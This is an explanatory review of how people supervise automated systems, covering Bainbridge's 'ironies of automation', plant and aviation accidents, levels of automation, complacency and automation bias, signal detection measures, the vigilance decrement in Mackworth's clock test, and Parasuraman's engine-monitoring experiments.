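# Human Supervision of Highly Automated Systems: Monitoring, Alerts and Operator Attention

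## What supervising automation asks of a person

In supervisory control, a machine does the work while a person, the supervisor, sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. The supervisor may be a control-room operator, pilot, driver, nurse, trader or programmer. Some of the early engineering work was on undersea robots. In the 1970s, engineers wanted a mechanical arm that could run a short routine alone, such as unscrewing a nut and dropping it in a box, while someone at the surface watched and took back the controls when necessary. Since the 1940s, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have examined how well people do this sort of watching.

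In a chemical plant, for example, an operator sets the temperature of a reaction vessel to 80 °C, and a controller holds it there by opening and closing a valve on the cooling water. For most of a shift, the operator does nothing to the vessel. If scale slowly clogs the cooling pipe, she has to be watching the instruments, even though they have shown nothing of interest for weeks, and detect that a reading has left its normal range. She then has to diagnose the cause, because a clogged pipe, a faulty thermometer and an unusually hot reaction require different responses. Finally, she has to take over, cutting the feed and cooling the vessel by hand.

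A supervisor can notice a problem promptly but misdiagnose it, and then intervene in a way that makes it worse. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, describes an oil pipeline that burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Alarms sounded almost at once in the control centre, hundreds of miles away in Edmonton, Canada. For more than 17 hours, the controllers attributed them to a column separation, a gap in the flow that forms where a pipeline rises and falls over hills. Raising the pressure closes such a gap, so they ran the pumps twice, for a little under an hour and a half in total, which pushed oil out through the break. More than 800,000 gallons spilled into a river.

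In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley group several supervisory duties together: deciding whether to intervene, detecting a critical event, and accepting or rejecting a computer's action. In all of them, the person is outside the loop of acting and seeing the results. The out-of-the-loop problem is that someone who has been watching a task instead of doing it takes over more slowly and performs worse.

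### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is still the usual starting point for explaining why supervising automation is hard. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean circumstances that produce the opposite of what one would expect. Her examples came from process plants and flight decks.

A designer who regards people as unreliable and inefficient will automate as much of their work as possible. But designers also make errors, and these cause problems in the running plant. The operator is left with the tasks that nobody can think how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them.

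Most of what remains is monitoring, plus the occasional emergency in which the operator must take over or call someone more experienced. An emergency takes more skill than ordinary running because something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. Yet operators of an automated plant no longer get the routine practice that would have maintained that skill. Without practice, they lose their feel for how far and how fast to move a control, and their knowledge of the process fades too. People readily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

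An operator also needs to know what the process is doing right now. Manual operators, she noted, might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time to do this and acts on very little information.

Bainbridge predicted that an operator who takes over in this condition may make the process swing back and forth, unable to tell whether the readings show a fault in the system or his own clumsy correction. Strauch links this prediction to an accident on a cruise ship. Two captains had entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system and then raised its steering limit, trying to silence alarms. They handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. When the ship began turning more and more sharply, the second mate switched to manual steering, as operators learn to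 do when automation behaves strangely. His corrections amplified the swings until the ship heeled 24 degrees, and 298 people were hurt.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was in one respect the worse half of the job, although it looks easier. Citing laboratory work from the 1940s, she argued that even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings every hour helps little, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

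Bainbridge's deeper objection is that the operator is asked to check a computer that the company bought because it does the job better than the operator. If the rules are explicit, the computer applies them faster, and to more variables, than a person can follow, so the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that same judgement should overrule the machine. Bainbridge called the task impossible, which seems too strong as a general claim. Checking a result is often easier than producing it, and an operator who could never compute the best cooling schedule can still see that a vessel is too hot. Her objection holds best where bad results appear late, or where the supervisor has no measurement apart from the machine's own.

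Automation can also delay the visible signs of a fault. In the vessel with the clogged pipe, the controller compensates by opening the valve further, and the temperature stays at 80 °C until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge called this camouflage. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to San Francisco that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit, sounded an alert and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive, and the pilots regained control only after the forces of the dive had pulled out the landing gear, which slowed the aircraft.

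Bainbridge recommended that a system shut itself down automatically when doing so is simple and inexpensive. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Automation should fail obviously, and it should monitor the variables it is correcting for unusual movements. Operators should have some hands-on control in each shift or else practice on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. If operators must check the computer's decisions in detail, it has to use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. She advised against the popular idea of artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting the computer.

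In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge treated operator motivation as a serious problem. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators switched the process to manual. She described the job that automation had left them as "very boring but very responsible". The best automated systems may need the most spending on operator training because they so rarely need a person to step in, and few companies will find that spending easy to justify.

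### What had changed by 2017

Bainbridge argued mostly from principle and cited no particular accidents. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, added examples of accidents, including several he had helped investigate. He concluded that the ironies Bainbridge described were still unresolved, and he added some that had become apparent in the decades since her paper.

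Automation can hide a weak operator. The captain of a turboprop that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two flight examinations, passing each on the second attempt. By one airline's figures, about 2% of pilots failed such examinations at the time. He usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches, but on that aircraft the pilot still had to control the speed by hand. In snow, with nothing visible outside, he attended to the flight path and let the speed drop until the aircraft stalled.

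An industry can study an error closely and still repeat it. Airliners have an autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a speed that the pilots select. In New York in 1984, a DC-10 landed 30 knots too fast and ran off the runway. Near Amsterdam in 2009, a Boeing 737 slowed to 107 knots when its crew had selected 144, and nine people died. In San Francisco in 2013, a Boeing 777 struck the edge of the runway about 20 knots too slow, and three people died. In each case the crew believed that the autothrottle was controlling the speed and did not check. The autothrottle had malfunctioned in the first two accidents. In the third, it had stopped controlling speed after a routine action by a pilot, and only a small visual cue marked the change. Such repetition is rare, because airlines and regulators read accident reports carefully and usually change training in response.

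Strauch blames part of this on designers who add functions faster than companies can teach people to use them. A 2013 review by the US aviation regulator found that pilots often learned the automation by themselves, on ordinary flights.

Strauch's paper also contains the main evidence against a pessimistic view of human supervision of automation. In 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year. When Strauch wrote, its last fatal commercial jet accident was the one in San Francisco, and the fatal airline accident before that was in 2009. He credits better hardware, software, procedures, oversight and training, as well as systems that warn pilots of terrain and other aircraft. Accident files record the takeovers that went wrong but omit the faults that crews caught in time, so they are not enough to calculate how often supervisors fail. The improved safety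 record is consistent with these failed takeovers if automation prevents many accidents and the remaining ones cluster around moments when a person has to notice a problem and step in.

Strauch did not expect these problems to be resolved. No developer can promise a system without faults, so regulators and the public will still want a person at hand, and that person will be left with the tasks Bainbridge described.

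### Degrees of automation

Automated systems vary greatly in how much work they leave to the person. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-step scale for this in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which later writers have often copied and adjusted. The version below follows the one in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998).

| Level | What the computer does |
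|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it |
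| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for a supervisor whose attention has wandered. Her inattention stalls the work at level 5, because nothing happens until she responds, but at level 6 the system acts unless she objects, so a wrong action goes ahead if she misses it.

A single scale of automation combines choices that a designer can make separately. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore distinguished four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the chemical plant, sensors gather temperature and flow readings. Software may interpret the readings to predict when the vessel will pass its safe limit. It may also recommend cutting the feed, and it may close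 the feed valve itself. If the plant automates only the gathering and interpreting, operators still run the process every day and stay in practice, but if software also chooses and carries out the actions, they only monitor it.

The National Research Council's panel added the rule that the less certain an action's consequences are, the less automated the choice of that action should be. Passing an aircraft to the next air traffic controller has a predictable result, so a computer may do it. An instruction to a pilot has a less certain result, because the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply.

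These schemes are better at describing systems than at predicting how people will perform with them. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agreed with much of his criticism of the evidence for predictions based on such levels. They wrote that human-factors models had been of little use for predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control. Professional pilots may need fewer distinctions. According to Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, some aircraft operators count three levels: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short stretches, and leaving it coupled to the flight computer for hours.

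### Awareness, complacency and bias

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. The plant operator has it if she knows that the cooling valve is unusually far open, that the cooling must therefore be weak, and that the temperature will climb once the valve can open no further.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than is warranted by its real failure rate. An operator who checks at a sensible rate will still miss a fault occasionally, so a missed fault does not prove complacency.

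Automation bias is relying on a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking the evidence oneself. An operator shows it if she shuts down a sound vessel on a computer's advice even though a thermometer she can see reads normal. She also shows it if she ignores a rising temperature reading because no alarm has sounded.

Compliance is acting when an alert sounds. Frequent false alarms tend to wear it down.

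Reliance means that the operator neither acts nor checks the system while no alert sounds. This saves effort as long as the alarm catches nearly every fault, but it also means the operator isn't checking when the alarm misses one.

Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explained both in terms of attention. They concluded that complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. By this account, complacency has less to do with laziness than the everyday word implies, because the supervisor is directing limited attention to where it seems to be needed. Parasuraman and Riley had earlier used the word "misuse" for relying too heavily on automation, whether the result is a failure of monitoring or a biased decision.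 Designers can help by showing supervisors what the automation is doing. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, requires that a system keep its user informed of its mode, intent, function, output and any failure or degradation.

### Measuring detection

Signal detection theory provides a common way to measure how well people and alarms distinguish real faults from harmless variation. On each occasion, a fault is either present or absent, and the person or alarm either reports a fault or does not.

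| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Hit | False alarm |
| No report | Miss | Correct rejection |

Let H be the share of real faults that the detector reports, and F the share of fault-free occasions on which it reports one anyway. Two numbers then describe its performance:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that proportion of the curve's area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) about −1 and z(0.023) about −2.

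The formulas rest on a simple picture. Each look at the instruments yields some amount of evidence for a fault, and that amount varies from look to look along a bell curve. When a fault is present the whole curve sits higher by d′ standard deviations. The detector reports whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold k, measured from the middle of the no-fault curve. It follows that z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting gives d′, the sensitivity: how well the detector tells faults from noise, whatever its readiness to report. The response criterion c works out as k − d′/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves. A positive c belongs to a strict detector that wants a lot of evidence, a negative c to a lenient one. (A false-alarm rate of exactly zero has no finite z, so researchers with few observations have to adjust such rates slightly before they calculate.)

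Three detectors with the same sensitivity can behave very differently. In the last column below, the assumed fault rate is one in a thousand occasions.

| Criterion | H | F | d′ | c | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.977 | 0.50 | 2 | −1 | about 1 in 510 |
| Neutral | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2 | 0 | about 1 in 190 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.023 | 2 | +1 | about 1 in 47 |

Because faults are so rare, 46 out of 47 alerts are false even with the strict detector, which misses half of all faults. Moving the threshold can reduce either misses or false alarms, but only by increasing the other. To reduce both, an engineer has to raise d′ with better sensors or better analysis.

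A supervisor who reports fewer faults late in a shift may have become worse at telling real faults from noise, or may only want more evidence before reporting one. Distinguishing between these explanations requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

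## Watching for rare signals in the clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews patrolled the Bay of Biscay for hours at a time, watching radar screens for the blips of German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a recent review, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

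Nobody could count the submarines an operator missed on a real patrol, so Mackworth built a task in which he knew the time of every signal. In his clock test, a person watched a 6-inch pointer move in a circle over a plain white surface, one step each second, and had to report each time it jumped two steps at once. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the frequency as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or about one movement in every hundred. Some people watched for an hour without a break and others for two hours.

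Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter on tank crews' alertness. Researchers call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decrement was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. A radar operator on a long patrol would therefore have spent most of the flight at the lower level of accuracy.

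### What makes the decline worse

Rare, brief and faint signals are the hardest to keep detecting. Teichner (1972) compared 37 studies that used simple signals and found that detection during a watch depended mainly on how well people could detect the signal at the start. Lengthening a signal helps, up to about four seconds. Strengthening it also helps, even late in a watch. In one experiment with sound pulses, researchers turned up the volume halfway through, and people detected more signals for the rest of the session. Signals that come at irregular times or in unexpected places are harder to catch.

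People also detect fewer signals when the event rate is higher, and their performance usually declines more steeply. An event is anything the watcher has to inspect, whether or not it is a signal, so each movement of Mackworth's pointer is an event. Several experimenters found that a higher rate still did harm when they added signals in proportion, so the effect isn't only due to signals making up a smaller share of events. Timing matters too, because regular events give the watcher a moment's rest in between. When Scerbo and colleagues made the timing irregular, people had to watch continuously and did worse.

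### Caution and sensitivity

Suppose that a watcher reports 85% of the double jumps in her first half-hour and 70% in her last, while her false alarms fall from 5% of ordinary movements to 2%. From the bell curve, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so at the start

d′ = 1.04 + 1.64 ≈ 2.7 and c = −½(1.04 − 1.64) = 0.3.

By the end, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.02) is −2.05, which gives

d′ = 0.52 + 2.05 ≈ 2.6 and c = −½(0.52 − 2.05) ≈ 0.8.

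She can still tell a double jump from a single one almost as well as before, but she now wants more evidence before reporting a double jump. The table shows two other ways her hits could have fallen to about 70%.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-hour | 85% | 5% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Later: more cautious | 70% | 2% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Later: false alarms unchanged | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
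| Later: looks away a sixth of the time | 71% | 4% | 2.3 | 0.6 |

The last row is a problem for researchers because the formulas give lower sensitivity and greater caution, even though the watcher's eyesight and standard of evidence have not changed while she is looking at the clock.

Early researchers counted only hits and so could not separate these cases. Donald Broadbent, a British psychologist, suggested at a 1961 symposium that most of the decline came from a stricter criterion. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the argument from there. By 1977, a review by John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had found that the criterion consistently became stricter with time on watch. A fall in sensitivity was much less common and, where statistically significant, amounted to about 20%.

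Raja Parasuraman worked out in 1979 when sensitivity does fall. He had people listen for 45 minutes to sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listeners heard bursts of noise and had to report any that contained a tone. Others heard tones and had to report any that were slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing each tone with their memory of the usual one. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations of task and speed, as they would if listeners were growing more cautious. But sensitivity (d′) fell only when the task relied on memory and the sounds came at the faster rate. Earlier studies fitted this pattern, although some that combined a memory task with a fast rate had found no loss of sensitivity.

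Mackworth's clock seems to meet both conditions, because the pointer moves every second and the watcher has to remember how far it normally goes. Yet in 1968 Jane Mackworth found that d′ did not fall on a clock of this kind, only on one whose hand moved smoothly and occasionally paused. The decline in the original test was therefore probably due mostly to caution or inattention.

Later work extended the claim about sensitivity, then questioned it. See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them, including tasks outside Parasuraman's category. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many modern tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms from the start. If a watcher then becomes more cautious, her hits fall but her false alarms barely can, so her calculated sensitivity drops even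 if her actual sensitivity has not. To test this, they asked people to report words for four-legged animals, and in one version added harder non-targets, the names of animals without four legs. When they analysed only the responses to targets and these harder non-targets, the criterion shifted and sensitivity held steady.

Klein and Feltmate accept the warning but think Thomson and colleagues ignored too much of the older evidence. Newer methods estimate lapses separately. McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied signal strength, compared early with late performance, and found greater caution, more lapses and some real loss of sensitivity. But when another group applied the method to a large existing dataset, the apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses. Greater caution is the best-supported part of the decrement, but how much sensitivity people lose outside fast tasks that load memory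 is still uncertain.

### Why watchers change

Some of the growing caution is reasonable. Training sessions usually pack many signals into a short time, so a new watcher starts out expecting too many and reports them too readily. As she learns how rare they are, she becomes more cautious about reporting them. Craig tested this idea on 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for it. People at first made more reports than there were signals, and the number of reports then fell towards the number of signals.

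Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the formula for the best criterion, here written as β, the number of times likelier the evidence must be under a signal than under noise before the watcher reports it:

best β = [P(noise) ÷ P(signal)] × [V(correct rejection) + C(false alarm)] ÷ [V(hit) + C(miss)]

P stands for probability, V for the value of a correct response and C for the penalty for an error. In the bell-curve model, c is the natural logarithm of β divided by d′. One movement in a hundred is a signal in the clock test, so the first ratio is 99. If only errors count and both kinds carry the same penalty, β is 99 and the best c is about 1.7, so the watcher in the example is too lenient even at the end. If a miss carries fifty times the penalty of a false alarm, the best c is about 0.25. In that case, her criterion was about right at the start and she later became too cautious. A radar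 operator hunting submarines is presumably closer to the second case.

A cautious watcher can also become more cautious, because she misses the weaker signals and concludes that signals are even rarer than she thought.

Rarity causes people to miss targets even when they haven't been watching for long. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, as airport staff do with X-rays of bags. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did. This rare-target effect may occur because someone who almost never finds anything stops looking sooner, or wants stronger evidence before reporting a target.

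Expectation alone does not explain why watching is so tiring. The psychologist Joel Warm and his colleagues developed resource theory, which holds that sustained attention uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can replenish them. *Vigilance and Target Detection* collects evidence that the work is hard. In one three-hour experiment, watching for brighter lights raised stress hormones, just as a hectic task with buttons, levers and pedals did. People rate watching as more mentally demanding than mental arithmetic, and self-reported fatigue more than doubled during a 40-minute watch. These findings count against the older view that watching is dull but restful. They are weaker evidence that a resource runs out, because a bored and frustrated person who has to sit still might also report high workload and fatigue.

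The main rival theory is that the task gives people too little to do, so their minds wander. Some versions treat this as a sort of calculation, in which people shift their attention elsewhere once they learn how seldom the task needs it. The case of Brian Shackel, a volunteer in a 1952 study, offers a little support. He took the clock test over several nights without sleep, and his scores did not drop. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* explains that he paced the room counting the clicks, and looked to see whether the pointer had gone further than his count. He had 15 seconds to respond, so he usually caught the double jump in time. Counting was hard work, but he found it easier than staring in silence.

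The boredom theory doesn't easily explain why people perform worse when events come faster, since a faster rate gives them more to do. Depletion is hard to reconcile with one of Mackworth's two-hour conditions, in which people watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. After an hour, a caller encouraged them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply even though the call gave them no real rest.

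Physiological arousal probably matters as well. Stimulants reduce the decrement in people, and caffeine reduces a similar decline in jumping spiders. The spiders' decline is unlikely to result from weighing the consequences of a false alarm. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain all these findings. They expect several causes to act together, with the contribution of each varying by task.

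### Watching at work

Some researchers think the decrement reflects laboratory conditions more than actual jobs. Mackie pointed out in 1987 that people at work seldom sit and watch one thing for long. Hancock argued in 2013 that the displays and rules of typical experiments cause the decline by making people bored and taking away control over their own actions.

In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) tested how experienced people watch when they have other duties. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, each served as the monitoring pilot on three flight segments of about 16 minutes in a training simulator. Monitoring pilots watch for problems while the other pilot flies. Their duties include calling out as the aircraft nears each altitude it has to reach. Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the flight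 or about something else.

The pilots missed 35 of 142 altitude callouts, or 25%, and did no worse at the end of a segment than at the beginning. Other duties partly explain the misses, because they distracted pilots from the altitude. Pilots made 42% of the callouts that came due while they were talking or operating equipment, compared with 82% when they were only monitoring. But these duties also kept their minds on the flight. When pilots had no such duties, their thoughts were elsewhere in 43% of the checks.

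The pilots seemed to have some control over when their minds wandered. On the approach to the airport, they often had to wait for a controller to assign the next altitude, and they did most of their daydreaming during those waits, with little apparent harm. During the earlier arrival phase, one altitude followed another without a break. Pilots who reported wandering thoughts in that phase had made 68% of the preceding callouts, compared with 91% for those thinking about the flight. Some of these groups were small, one with only 13 callouts, so the percentages are uncertain.

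With the highest level of automation engaged, the flying pilot and the monitoring pilot both mostly watch the automation. Yet the pilots reported wandering thoughts in 21% of checks in the flying role and 41% in the monitoring role. Casner and Schooler suggest that the monitoring role itself may make a pilot feel less involved.

Their results support Mackie on how performance changes over time, but the overall level of performance is hardly reassuring. In older experiments with complicated displays, people similarly showed little or no decline over several hours but missed many signals throughout. The study of pilots cannot rule out a decrement on a long, quiet flight, because its segments were short and full of interruptions. A missed callout also does not always mean a missed signal, since a pilot may see the altitude and forget to say it.

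Other jobs do show a decline over time. Soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty became slower to detect pop-up targets, and the researchers suggested limiting such duty to an hour or less. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a review of studies from military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work that found performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes. Experienced lifeguards' performance also declined, but less than that of others.

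Sharpe and colleagues go too far when they attribute most of the variation in performance to time on task. They rely on partial eta squared, which in studies of this kind usually leaves out differences between people. Some of their other examples concern night shifts and poor sleep, which can impair people before a watch begins. They are still right that experience and motivation help, but that a work schedule should not depend on them to keep attention steady.

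### Breaks, feedback and test signals

Rest is the simplest remedy. Mackworth's volunteers recovered fully when they had a half-hour break between two half-hour watches. Much shorter pauses can also work. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

Appeals for greater effort are less dependable. Mackworth's telephone message worked. He also told some volunteers that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then expect more signals, but their detection did not improve.

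Telling people which signals they have missed reduces or even removes the decrement. In most real jobs, though, nobody has that information. If a radar operator misses a submarine, for example, the crew doesn't know it was there.

An organisation can get around this by inserting artificial test signals into the real stream and giving the watcher feedback on whether she caught each one. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. The test signals also remind her what a signal looks like and make signals more frequent. By the formula for β, more frequent signals justify a more lenient criterion, so she should catch more of the real ones but also raise more false alarms.

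Such signals have drawbacks. Gawron compares them to crying wolf, since a watcher who has met many false threats may doubt a real one, and notes an experiment in which irrelevant signals made people much slower to detect the real ones. Bainbridge advises against raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, out of a similar worry about trust. A test signal differs from a deliberate malfunction if the watcher learns immediately that it was a test and the equipment has worked correctly throughout. It also has to look like a real signal, or the watcher will only get better at spotting tests.

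## Missed failures in the engine-monitoring experiments

People taking the clock test only had to watch, without help from a machine. A supervisor usually also has other work, and the automation deals with most faults before she needs to. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied monitoring under those conditions in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people took part in two experiments, using a simplified cockpit simulation on a personal computer.

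*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes what appears to be the main experiment in more detail. Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. They also monitored four engine gauges for temperature and pressure, whose pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale. When a fault occurred, a pointer shifted and wavered around a different point.

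An automatic system monitored the gauges. When it detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the problem in four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to notice the fault from the pointer and press the right key. After ten seconds, the gauge returned to normal even if the person had not responded.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults at unpredictable moments. The researchers varied how many of them the monitor caught.

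| Reliability of the monitor | Caught by the monitor, per block | Left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Varying | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

Participants first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then worked through four half-hour sessions. The researchers told them that the gauges were now automated and that they should concentrate on the target and the fuel. Participants were also told that the monitor was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the monitor off, so participants had to catch all 16 faults in each block themselves.

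In the first ten minutes, the group whose monitor had constant reliability and the group whose monitor varied in reliability did not differ significantly in how many of the monitor's misses they caught, but they did in every later block. After 40 minutes, the varying group was catching more than 80% of the misses, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The averages usually quoted for the experiment are 82% for the varying group and 33% for the constant group. When the monitor stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but still did worse than the varying group.

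Parasuraman and colleagues had expected this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on mindlessness. Langer proposed that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that this view is reinforced if the device keeps behaving the same way. People are less likely to settle on a fixed view of a monitor whose performance noticeably rises and falls.

The number of failures to find does not by itself explain why people with the varying monitor did better. Over the first 100 minutes, the constant low monitor left each person 70 faults to detect, the varying one 45 and the constant high one 20. Yet people with the constant low monitor detected no larger a share than people with the constant high one. This comparison is weak because the 24 people were divided among four schedules (the varying monitor could start high or low), with about six people in each group.

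A supervisor's inattention matters less while the automation is reliable. If the quoted averages held in every block, the supervisor and monitor together would have caught about 15.2 of the 16 faults when the monitor's reliability varied, 14.7 when it was constantly high, and only 11.3 when it was constantly low. As long as it keeps working, the highly reliable monitor with an inattentive supervisor does nearly as well as the varying monitor with an attentive one.

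In the second experiment, the gauges were the only task, and people detected the monitor's failures very efficiently, regardless of its reliability. They could evidently see a displaced pointer well enough, but having other things to do made them miss it.

### A single failure

Even the better monitor in these experiments failed twice every ten minutes, and no airline would keep such a device. One could reasonably object that how people behave with it is weak evidence of how they would behave with equipment that fails once in several years.

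Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, therefore had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session, either in the first ten minutes or in the last ten. People were again more likely to miss the failure when they also had to manage the target and the fuel. They also missed it more often late in the session than early, which resembles the vigilance decrement of the clock test. So the poor detection found in 1993 was not an artefact of frequent failures. One failure in half an hour is still far more than a pilot would meet, and each session records only whether a person detected that one failure, so the experiment is better evidence that the problem persists than of how large it is.

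### Where the attention goes

Neglect has very different consequences in the three cockpit tasks. An operator who stops steering sees the target drift away, but one who stops checking the gauges usually sees no effect, because the monitor handles most faults and the ones it misses disappear after ten seconds. She may never learn that she missed anything. Each period without apparent trouble seems to confirm that she can safely look elsewhere, so she checks the gauges even less.

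Parasuraman and Manzey built their 2010 model around this loop in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The model starts from a person's readiness to leave a machine unchecked, which depends on the machine's reliability and consistency, the person's attitudes and the amount of other work. When this readiness is high, the person samples less of the raw information, or looks at it without taking it in. While the automation works, this has no bad consequences, which makes the person even readier to leave it unchecked. When the person notices a failure, the process reverses for a while.

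In the model, the same narrowing of attention leads operators to miss failures, as in the engine experiments, and to follow wrong advice without checking it, which later research on recommendations examined. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and they concluded that automation bias also affects teams and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

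One result from the original experiment does not fit this account well. If people have a fixed supply of attention, the varying group, which watched the gauges better, should have steered or managed fuel worse. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference on either task, and took this to mean that the varying group had not drawn effort away from them. But the groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. People may also have been able to glance at the four gauges while the target was steady and the tanks were full, so the constant group may have had spare attention that it didn't use.

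*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduced the main findings, including the benefit of varying reliability, with a connectionist model, in which simple linked units learn from experience. Because such a model cannot be smug or lazy, its success shows that the findings can be explained without assuming a character flaw in operators. It does not prove that people learn in the same way.

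The loop also implies that better automation makes its supervisor less attentive. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) uses Mica Endsley's name for this problem, the automation conundrum. The more dependable a system is, the less aware its supervisor is of its state, and so the less able to step in when it fails.

### How much checking is enough

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki objected to the word "complacency". In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they write that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing a signal, when the fault may lie in a badly designed system. They also argue that a researcher has to know how often an operator should have looked before calling the operator complacent.

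A simple calculation, using timings from the engine experiment and invented penalties, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose each look at the gauges lowers performance on the other tasks by 1 unit, and each missed fault counts as a loss of 20 units. A fault stays visible for ten seconds, so looking every ten seconds catches every fault and takes 60 looks per block. Looking every 20 seconds takes 30 looks and catches half the faults.

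| Strategy | Total cost with 2 failures per block | Total cost with 7 failures per block |
|---|---|---|
| Look every 10 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Look every 20 seconds | 30 + 20 = 50 | 30 + 70 = 100 |
| Never look | 40 | 140 |

With the more reliable monitor, the best strategy is never to look, and an operator who follows it will miss every failure. With the less reliable monitor, the best strategy is to look every 10 seconds. Looking every 20 seconds is never best, because in this calculation each extra look gives the same improvement until the operator catches every failure. If the penalty for a missed fault is 50 units instead of 20, never looking brings a penalty of 100 even with two failures, and looking every 10 seconds is best with either monitor.

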